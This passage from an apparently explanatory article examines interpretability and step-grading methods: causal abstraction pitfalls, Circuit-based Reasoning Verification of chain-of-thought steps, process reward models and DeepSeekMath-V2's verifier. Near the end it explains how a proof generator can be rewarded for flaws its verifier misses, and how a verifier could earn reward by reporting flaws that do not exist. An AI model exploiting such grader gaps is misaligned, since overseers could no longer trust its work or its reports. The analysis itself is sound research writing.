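Some matches failed. A third algorithm for the equality task copies x₁ unchanged and does everything else in a single step. It scored about 50% with every type of map, no better than chance. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,280,000 swaps, it scored no more than 55% even on those swaps. When they trained it on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on them. They concluded the map was probably too small to learn the complicated function that the proof requires. In another case, a Pythia model had learned the names task, but even complex maps couldn't match the algorithm to it. Sutter and colleagues suspected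 they had trained the map poorly.

Both explanations are plausible. But if a failure can always be attributed to the map, it is weak evidence against the algorithm. A pass is also weak evidence for the algorithm when the map is very flexible.

### Several algorithms for one network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several incompatible explanations of a small network can satisfy the same criteria. The explanations can differ in the algorithm they propose or in the part of the network they match it to. The evidence then doesn't single out one explanation, which is called non-identifiability.

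Some of these cases aren't real conflicts. In the equality task, the algorithm that works out the left equality first is a less detailed version of the one that works out both, so a network could follow both algorithms. But (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) have different intermediate results, so a network that computes a + b without computing b + c isn't following the second.

Researchers can also agree on the algorithm but remain uncertain where the network represents a particular variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that more than one map can connect a given algorithm to a given network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a network and an algorithm agree under interventions from the claim that a particular block of the network represents a particular variable. The first claim can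 be true without establishing the second, which matters for monitoring because anyone monitoring a variable needs to know where it is.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can have the predicted effect by activating a normally dormant pathway. They called this an interpretability illusion.

For example, suppose a layer contains three numbers, (*u*, *v*, *w*), and the network's output is 2*v* + *w*. Both *u* and *w* are 1 for plural sentences and −1 for singular ones. Because *v* is always 0, the output comes entirely from *w*.

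A researcher now swaps along the diagonal between *u* and *v*, from a plural source (1, 0, 1) into a singular base (−1, 0, −1). The swap adds 1 to both *u* and *v*, which gives (0, 1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 2 − 1 = 1, the plural answer. The later layers ignore *u*, and *v* never varied until the researcher changed it, so the new output is not good evidence that the network stores plurality along this diagonal.

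Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations people would want to accept. Later layers ignore some directions in the activations, and a genuine representation doesn't have to be at right angles to all of them. Swapping activations along such a representation can therefore move them partly in a direction that has no effect, without misleading anyone. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how that team trained and evaluated its swaps.

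The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Makelov and colleagues didn't reject subspace swaps, and they discussed what further evidence would justify trusting one. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. In the example above, further tests would expose the mistake by showing that the network doesn't need the diagonal, even though the diagonal can control the answer. Setting *u* and *v* to 0 leaves every answer unchanged, while setting *w* to 0 makes the singular and plural outputs identical.

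### Allowing only linear maps

The most common way to prevent trivial matches is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, which has some support. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) describes it as a recurring observation that high-level concepts behave like approximately linear directions. But Sutter and colleagues cite work that found exceptions, with the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. A researcher who assumes linear storage to run the test can't treat a pass as independent evidence for that assumption.

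Linear maps made the Pythia results more believable. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task around training step 3,000, and the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly throughout training and even before it. But the linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that the linear map had also learned part of the task.

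In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem with linear maps. They tested a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". A competent language model shouldn't follow this rule, yet they found a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, that let them change which verb a Pythia model favoured by swapping the subject's gender.

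The map connected two unrelated directions in the activations. One separated masculine from feminine subjects, and the other pushed the verb towards singular or plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a "parasite feature". They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Unlike *v* in the example above, the controlling direction can be active in ordinary runs, so checking for dormant directions won't always reveal the problem.

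Nobody is likely to believe the gender rule, but the other main example is a plausible algorithm for addition. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, while adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If a network has a variable for the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this effect reliably in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map could. A researcher might have concluded that the model uses a carry variable stored in this part of its activations.

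Sutter, Yao and colleagues then erased the two dimensions the map relied on. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% (±0.13 points), so the chosen pair may have mattered slightly, but addition didn't depend on it. They could also link the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which a real carry wouldn't produce. The erasure test relies on its own assumption, that the rest of the network doesn't compensate for the missing dimensions. They acknowledge that language models sometimes do compensate, so they treat the small drop as strong evidence rather than proof.

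### New inputs and simpler maps

Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to train it. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences, and untrained models still scored 100%. When Sutter and colleagues used only new names in the test, even a complex map couldn't match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

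This control is useful because it separated a network that could do the task from one that couldn't. But it assumes that the evaluator knows what has to be new, which here meant names rather than just sentences. It also doesn't establish which algorithm the trained model uses, since a flexible map might also carry the wrong algorithm over to new inputs.

Researchers could also penalise complicated maps. As the Pythia model trained, simpler maps became sufficient, and even one-layer non-linear maps eventually scored perfectly. This suggests that the complexity of the map a network requires reflects something about what the network has learned. But a penalty assumes that networks store their real variables in a simple form, and researchers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. It isn't obvious whether a 95% match with a linear map is better evidence than a 100%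 match with a two-layer map. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide, and note that researchers never settled the same question for probes, where control tasks were one proposed answer. A penalty also wouldn't have excluded the parasite features, because the maps that found them were linear.

### Testing rival algorithms on a known network

A high score is more informative if a plausible rival algorithm gets a low one. Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks they had trained to follow a known algorithm. The training method, from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), performs swaps and adjusts the network's weights until chosen neurons behave like the algorithm's variables.

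The task involved three yes-or-no facts, *P*, *Q* and *R*, each about whether two lists of numbers were equal. One algorithm works out "*P* and *Q*" and "*Q* and *R*", then checks whether either is true. The other works out *Q* and "*P* or *R*", then checks whether both are true. They always give the same answer, so no black-box test based only on answers could distinguish them. The table shows their approximate IIA in the second layer, where the researchers had planted the variables:

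| Algorithm planted in the network | Type of map | Planted algorithm | Rival algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*) | Linear | 100% | 75% |
| (*P* and *Q*) or (*Q* and *R*) | Non-linear | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| *Q* and (*P* or *R*) | Linear | 100% | 65% |
| *Q* and (*P* or *R*) | Non-linear | 100% | 100% |

With linear maps, the comparison identified the right algorithm both times. A score of 75% might have looked like partial support if nobody had tested the alternative. With non-linear maps, the rival did about as well as the planted algorithm on new inputs, so testing on new inputs didn't protect against the wrong algorithm in this experiment.

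This is the best evidence here for causal abstraction with linear maps, because the researchers knew the answer independently of the test. But they had trained particular neurons to hold the variables, which is an easy arrangement for a linear map to find. The result carries over to ordinary networks only if those networks store their variables in a similar way. Collins raised the same doubt about calibrating gravitational-wave detectors with artificial pulses.

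Comparing rivals also works only if the right algorithm is among the candidates. If a network used a third method, one of these two algorithms could still score higher than the other, so researchers would need a reason beyond the higher score to think that the winner was correct.

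## Circuit-based Reasoning Verification: finding wrong steps from internal computation

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) requires only examples of right and wrong reasoning steps, whereas causal abstraction requires a proposed algorithm. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). They analysed the internal computation of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at each step of its chain of thought, and trained a classifier to predict from that computation whether the step was wrong.

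One problem Zhao and colleagues used was 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model added 5 and 9, then wrote "7 * 14 = 98", and ended with 105 instead of 147. The multiplication is correct, but the model should have added the second 7 first. CRV flagged the step as wrong, and the researchers also claim to have found the cause of the error.

### From a written step to a prediction

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the activations for each word separately. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced every MLP with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP using a much longer list of numbers called features. Nearly all the features are zero for any given word, and researchers hope that each stands for a single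 concept.

In simplified form, a transcoder takes the MLP's input **x** and computes

**z** = TopK(W**x** + **b**), then **y** = *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + …

TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each **d** is the direction that one feature adds to the output. Training adjusts W, **b** and the directions to minimise the squared difference between **y** and the real MLP's output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same form, but its training target is its own input, so it breaks activations into features without imitating a computation. Neither training objective rewards features that make sense to people or that match how the network itself works.

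Zhao and colleagues gave each transcoder 131,072 features, allowed 128 to be active at once, and trained it on a text dataset of 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments). They then used a program to draw an attribution graph for each reasoning step. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens, and its links show how strongly one node influences another. The program starts from the model's prediction at the end of the step and traces the strongest influences backwards.

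Next, they removed the weaker nodes and links, keeping enough to account for about 80% of the influence on the prediction, and summarised what remained as numbers. These include the number of active features, their average and maximum activation, how many are in each layer, how densely the nodes are linked, and the probability of the most likely next token. Finally, they trained a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether a step was wrong.

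### Labels from a program and from another model

| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false (Boolean) expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | Program and Llama 3.3 70B, where they agreed |
| Arithmetic expressions | 155,434 | 1.2% | Program and Llama 3.3 70B, where they agreed |
| GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | Llama 3.3 70B alone |

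After each step, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the whole expression with the step's result filled in. A program then compared the new expression's value with the original's. In the example, the new expression should be 98 + 7, which equals 105, while the original equals 147, so the program would mark the step wrong. Checking only the written multiplication would have missed the error, because 7 × 14 is 98.

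This check relies on the model to rewrite the expression correctly, and it misses errors that leave the value unchanged, which can easily happen with Boolean expressions because they have only two possible values. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, also judge every step and dropping the steps where its judgment differed from the program's result. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the test may also be easier because some borderline errors are gone.

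Four of the researchers checked the larger Llama model's labels on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps. They agreed with the model on 84.1% of steps and with each other on 87.3%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.26 with the model and 0.42 with each other. Most disagreements concerned steps that came after an earlier mistake, where it's unclear what "correct" means. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first wrong step, so the labels they kept are probably better than these figures suggest. They give no such figures for the word problems, which only the larger model labelled, so a high score there would mean only that CRV can predict that model's labels.

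Neither source of labels used transcoders or graphs, so CRV could have failed the test. As a method of predicting errors, it isn't circular.

### Scores against simpler methods

Zhao and colleagues mainly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
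|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| Best method using only output probabilities | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Logistic regression probe | 52.9% | 54.2% | 55.9% |
| Small neural network probe | 53.6% | 54.4% | 56.0% |

CRV did best on every task. It also kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues scored arithmetic problems with five, seven and ten operators separately, so it wasn't just distinguishing long problems from short ones. The Boolean result is the least precise, because the test set was a fifth of the data and would contain only about 50 wrong steps. A standard approximation gives a margin of error of around eight percentage points either way, which is still much smaller than CRV's lead.

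Even the arithmetic score would be hard to use in practice, because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, CRV has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch 114 and raise about 3,660 false alarms, compared with about 6,260 for the best baseline. Only 3% of CRV's warnings would be right. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical monitor, partly because it takes a lot of computation.

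The probes are surprisingly weak. On the Boolean and word problems, both probes did best on the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before any other layer processes it, so their input was little more than a list of the tokens in the step. Other researchers have extracted much more information from activations. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 95% for a linear probe that detects errors. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a probe on a Llama 3.1 8B model reached 88% on multistep arithmetic, although it predicted whether transplanting an internal state would produce the right answer, not whether a step was wrong. These scores aren't directly comparable with CRV's, but they suggest a better probe might have narrowed the gap.

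Zhao and colleagues also didn't test a classifier that reads the step's text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that such a baseline can be hard to beat. For two Qwen3 models solving difficult mathematics problems, a probe on the activations predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 81%. A classifier using only 11 text features, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 78% for the smaller model and 77% for the larger one. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a much larger gap of 20 points between activations and text, so the apparent benefit of using activations may depend heavily on how good the text baseline is.

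A step's position in the reasoning is another possible shortcut. Subhnil and colleagues had a model continue its reasoning many times from different points to find the step after which it could hardly ever recover. This step usually came late, and none of their individual probes located it better than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' data, a wrong step is always the last one kept from its solution, and the size of an attribution graph may depend on how much text comes before the step. A baseline that used only length and position would show how much these matter.

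When Zhao and colleagues drew the graph just before the model wrote an arithmetic step, the AUROC was still 86.0%. The model hadn't yet made the error at that point, so the graph may have captured a faulty plan, or just signs that the problem was difficult.

### Transfer between kinds of task

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of task could find errors in another:

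| Training data | Boolean | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| Word problems | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

Most classifiers transferred poorly to new tasks. Only the arithmetic classifier beat the output-probability methods on a task it wasn't trained on, scoring 61.6% on Boolean expressions against their 58.8%. Two scores were below 50%, so in those cases the classifier tended to rate correct steps as more likely to be wrong than the steps that were wrong. Training on all three tasks restored most of the performance.

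Zhao and colleagues concluded that errors in different kinds of reasoning have different "structural fingerprints". That's possible, but the classifiers may instead have learned the incidental signs of difficulty in each dataset. The labelling method also differed between datasets, and transfer was better between the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, which shared a method, than between either and the word problems. Labelling the arithmetic steps with the larger model alone would show whether the labelling method contributed to this difference in transfer.

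"Structural" may also be the wrong word for what the classifier uses. Removing all the measurements of the graph's shape, such as its density and path lengths, lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Removing the statistics on feature activation and influence lowered it to 88.3%. The three groups of measurements probably overlap, so these drops understate what each group contributes, but the classifier doesn't need the graph's shape to do well.

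### How closely transcoders imitate the network

An attribution graph describes a modified model in which transcoders replace the MLPs. The graph is informative about the original model only if the transcoders imitate the MLPs well. Zhao and colleagues show that the transcoders' training error fell and levelled off, but they don't report how often the modified model writes the same steps as the original.

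A transcoder could also produce nearly the right output in the wrong way. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, therefore checks whether the influences within a graph add up consistently and whether the graph matches the behaviour of the original model.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It found that many features were close copies of single MLP neurons. In later layers, these "neuron features" often accounted for about half of all feature activity. The paper also tested how the output responded to small changes in the input, which matters because attribution graphs measure influence. The neuron features matched the original MLP fairly well, but the other features didn't.

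The other features also varied from one training run to the next. In transcoders with about 128,000 features, about as many as Zhao and colleagues used, only about 16,500 features had a close match in a second run with different random starting values. These accounted for 22% of feature activity, and about two thirds of them were neuron features. If this also applies to CRV's transcoders, an explanation that names a particular feature might not hold after retraining. The classifier's predictions could be more stable because they rely on counts and averages over many features.

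Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried a simpler replacement for the MLP, keeping only its most active neurons and training a small correction to the output. This replacement reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better. So some of what a transcoder learns to reproduce has little effect on the model's behaviour.

Transcoders were, however, much better than single neurons at isolating specific two-word phrases. The feature chosen for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for single neurons. Yet probes using the neurons detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 98.8%, another example of a high probe score that doesn't show what a unit represents.

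### Readable features from untrained networks

Researchers often support the use of SAEs by showing that people or language models can describe what SAE features respond to. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether being able to describe the features is evidence that a network has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights.

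For each of 100 features per SAE, a language model read passages that activated the feature and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where a word got new random numbers every time it appeared.

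The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been correct. Many of these features responded to only one or a few tokens, and a feature that responds only to "bank" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE may be correctly describing something simple that a random network does, such as preserving differences between words. A readable feature is therefore not evidence that the network learned a computation.

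They also found a measurement that did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models but not random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments that give SAEs some support. In one, description scores distinguished trained from random networks with a single layer. In the other, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

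Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. The fourth, which used the TopK rule as CRV's transcoders do, recovered 43% in this uneven case and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. This is somewhat reassuring for CRV, but Korznikov and colleagues consider the uneven case more realistic.

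They then trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted versions did nearly as well on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), the accuracy of feature descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did about as well (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of editing facts, which might involve making the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. That test trains a mask to choose which features to swap, so some of the success may come from the training, as with flexible maps in causal abstraction.

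Directions that stay "close to random" can still learn more than the phrase suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6. Completely frozen directions are a cleaner baseline, and they did worse on some tests. They explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, although in one comparison they matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

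They didn't test transcoders, and Zhao and colleagues didn't run CRV with random transcoders. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on transcoder activations to distinguish problems that a model could almost never solve from problems that it could have solved if it hadn't taken a fatal step. It beat their best baseline without activations by about five percentage points, and the same kind of classifier did worse on ordinary activations. They suspect that part of this advantage comes from the number of transcoder features, but they didn't compare it with an equally long list of random features either.

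A baseline like this would be especially useful for CRV. If CRV also scored near 92% on arithmetic with random transcoders, it would still predict errors, but its success wouldn't be evidence that the learned features matter. A much lower score with random transcoders would be good evidence that they do.

### Two corrected errors and their causes

To find out why the model multiplied too early in 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Zhao and colleagues examined the graph for the wrong step. The classifier's most important measurements showed unusually high activation in a late layer, which they traced to a feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model wrote "14 + 7 = 21" and went on to reach 147.

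In a second problem, −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model reached 41 and then subtracted it from −1, getting −42. Zhao and colleagues interpreted this as a failure to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. When they increased the activation of a multiplication feature, the model answered −41.

These interventions show that changing the features can change the answer. Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that the error patterns CRV detects are "causally implicated" in the errors, but two selected successes are weak evidence for this. The paper doesn't report how often such interventions fail, whether changing other equally active features would also work, or whether suppressing the multiplication feature causes errors in steps where multiplying is correct. Zhao and colleagues rightly call the experiment a proof of concept.

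The first feature is in the last layer, so it can affect the output only by making some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Suppressing it may have corrected the step just by making the model less likely to write "Multiply", which left "Add" as the next best choice. That would work whatever had caused the model to favour multiplication. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found something similar when a reasoning model wrote "Wait" after proposing an answer. The main contributors were features that promote the word "Wait". The graph showed no meaningful influence from the proposed answer and no features that checked it, although a reader would naturally take "Wait" as a sign of checking.

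The real cause of an error might not appear in the attribution graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that these graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information passed between words but not why the attention heads selected it. An order-of-operations error, for example, could easily begin with an attention head that selects the wrong bracket.

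A signal can also predict errors without giving researchers a way to correct them. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested four kinds of intervention, and none corrected the errors its probe had detected. One copied activations from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning, which made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing whole activations is much cruder than changing one feature, so this doesn't refute Zhao and colleagues' result, but it does show that a probe can detect errors accurately without identifying their cause.

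The evidence therefore supports CRV as a predictor of errors, most convincingly in arithmetic, where a program helped to label the steps. It doesn't yet support CRV's explanations of why the errors occur. To test the explanation for the first problem, researchers could suppress the multiplication feature in many arithmetic problems, including some where the model should multiply first. They could then compare the results with suppressing other features and with redirecting attention to the correct bracket. If redirecting attention fixed the errors without affecting correct multiplications, while suppressing the feature disrupted both mistaken and correct multiplications, the cause would be a misread bracket rather than the feature that Zhao and colleagues identified.

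## Process reward models: step graders that also train the reasoner

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each written step of a solution. Like CRV's classifier, it separates right steps from wrong ones, but it reads only the text, not the computation that produced it. Developers can have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score, or they can use the scores as rewards in training, so that the model writes more steps that score well. Either way, the grader influences which reasoning people see, so a high score from the same grader is poor evidence that the reasoning is sound.

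### Two ways to label a step

PRMs learn from steps that someone or something has already labelled. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" was for ambiguous steps, such as a valid step that was subtly misleading. Their PRM learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution:

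score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If three steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 of being correct, their product is 0.17, so one doubtful step is enough to give a whole solution a low score. When the PRM chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked one with the right final answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both a majority vote and a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right.

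Human marking is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023), by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, replaced it with sampling. A second model, the "completer", continues the solution from a given step eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's label is the share of continuations that succeed:

y = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (all continuations).

If 6 of the 8 continuations succeed, the step gets a label of 0.75. A "hard" label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does, so the same step would get 1.

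Suppose the step says that 17 × 6 = 112, when the product is 102. If six of the continuations redo the multiplication and reach the right answer, this false step still gets 0.75, or 1 under the hard rule. A correct step can get 0 if the problem is too hard for the completer to finish. A stronger completer could change either label even if the step stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, so by their definition 0.75 isn't a mistake. But Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that this score predicts success, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge whether the current step is correct. The score therefore has a construct validity problem as well as noise. Sampling 8,000 continuations instead of eight would reduce the noise, but the score still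 wouldn't measure correctness.

When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with rewards based on these labels, its accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. With rewards from a model trained on final answers, it rose to 81.8%. The known answers are an independent standard for measuring that improvement, but they don't show whether the model's reasoning steps got better.

### ProcessBench: first errors marked by people

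*ProcessBench* tests step grading directly. To build it, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions written by 12 language models and asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first wrong step in each, if there was one. As in CRV's data, steps after the first error don't count.

Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, until three gave the same result. The table shows how often a solution with the right final answer contained a wrong step, and how often the first three experts agreed on where a faulty solution went wrong:

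| Source of problems | Right answers with a wrong step | First three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 47.8% |

On the hardest problems, about half of the solutions with right answers were faulty. This is strong evidence against judging reasoning by its final answer. It also undermines labels based on sampled continuations, since many continuations that reach the right answer will contain errors.

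The experts' marks are independent of any PRM, but they aren't perfect. The agreement figures leave out the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded because no three of five experts agreed. The experts could also consult reference solutions, because even mathematicians hesitated over the harder problems without them.

A PRM's score on the benchmark is F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones:

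F1 = 2 × (faulty × sound) / (faulty + sound).

One PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the first error in 4.0% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions and passed 95.0% of the sound ones. Because it approves nearly everything, its F1 score of 7.7% reflects its performance better than the ordinary average of the two rates, 49.5%.

### How choosing the best answer hides a drift

Before ProcessBench, researchers usually tested a PRM by "best-of-N". A model writes N solutions, the PRM picks one, and a program checks its final answer. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained PRMs on labels from different sources and compared the two kinds of test:

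| Source of labels | Training solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Another model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The two tests rank the PRMs in opposite orders. The best-of-8 results are within a point of each other, and a majority vote (66.2%) did slightly better than all three, so the best-of-8 ranking means little by itself. But a developer who looked only at best-of-8 would have seen no reason to pay for human labels. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because those PRMs learned from the same solutions with different labels.

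Best-of-N tests score a PRM on whether the solution it picks has the right answer, so they can penalise a PRM for grading steps correctly. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer through an invalid step, and another is sound until a slip in the last line. A PRM that marks down the invalid step may choose the second solution, while one that ignores the reasoning and recognises plausible answers will choose the first and score higher. If developers keep whichever PRM does best on this test, they will tend to select PRMs that grade answers rather than steps.

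Zhang and colleagues found signs of this drift. Four publicly released PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Some solutions do go wrong at the end, but the team's own new PRMs gave the final step the lowest score much less often. On ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps, every earlier open PRM they tested found the error less than half the time on average.

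For its new PRMs, the Qwen team kept a training solution only if sampled continuations and a judging model placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRMs scored 73.5% and 78.3% on ProcessBench. Requiring two different methods to agree is in line with Campbell and Fiske's approach, but both methods relied on Qwen models and may share some errors. The Qwen team also built ProcessBench, but experts marked the errors in it, so the team's PRMs could still have scored poorly.

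These PRMs remain hard to beat. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a new method did 4.2% better than the Qwen PRM on the MATH problems, but the Qwen PRM was still the strongest overall in the comparison, which isn't a full ranking of current systems. A PRM trained on automatically generated "pseudo-labels" did very badly. The paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark.

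Step labels are harder to trust outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a PRM for systems that search for documents before answering, trained on labels from a language model. When a more capable model checked a sample of the labels, its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for search steps and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. The researchers say the last figure is low because judging whether a passage of reasoning adds anything useful is subjective, and note that reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample. But if two graders barely agree on what a good reasoning step is, a PRM trained on one grader's labels learns that grader's preferences.

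### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier that trains a generator

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and checks them. Its verifier reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a single score *s*: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Because it scores the whole proof rather than each step, the verifier isn't strictly a PRM, but its scores train the proof-writing model, the generator, as a PRM's might.

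The researchers first asked mathematicians to score a sample of proofs. They trained the verifier to match those scores, with a reward of 1 minus the size of the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score. Then they trained the generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the researchers used its new proofs to train the next version of the verifier.

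Under the first version of this reward, a verifier could get full marks for giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaws it reported did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to train a "meta-verifier", which checks that the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The rise is weak evidence that the analyses improved, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier used to set the reward. New ratings from experts would have been stronger evidence.

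The generator also has to assess its own proof and give it a score, *s*′. If the output has the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*,

where *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The formula gives these rewards when *m* is 1:

| Proof | Generator's own score | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
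| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the second and third rows, admitting a flaw receives a higher reward than denying it, as the researchers intended. The weakness is in the last row, where a flawed proof that gets past the verifier receives the same reward as a correct one, so training can reward the generator for errors that the verifier misses.

### Why agreement between them is weak evidence

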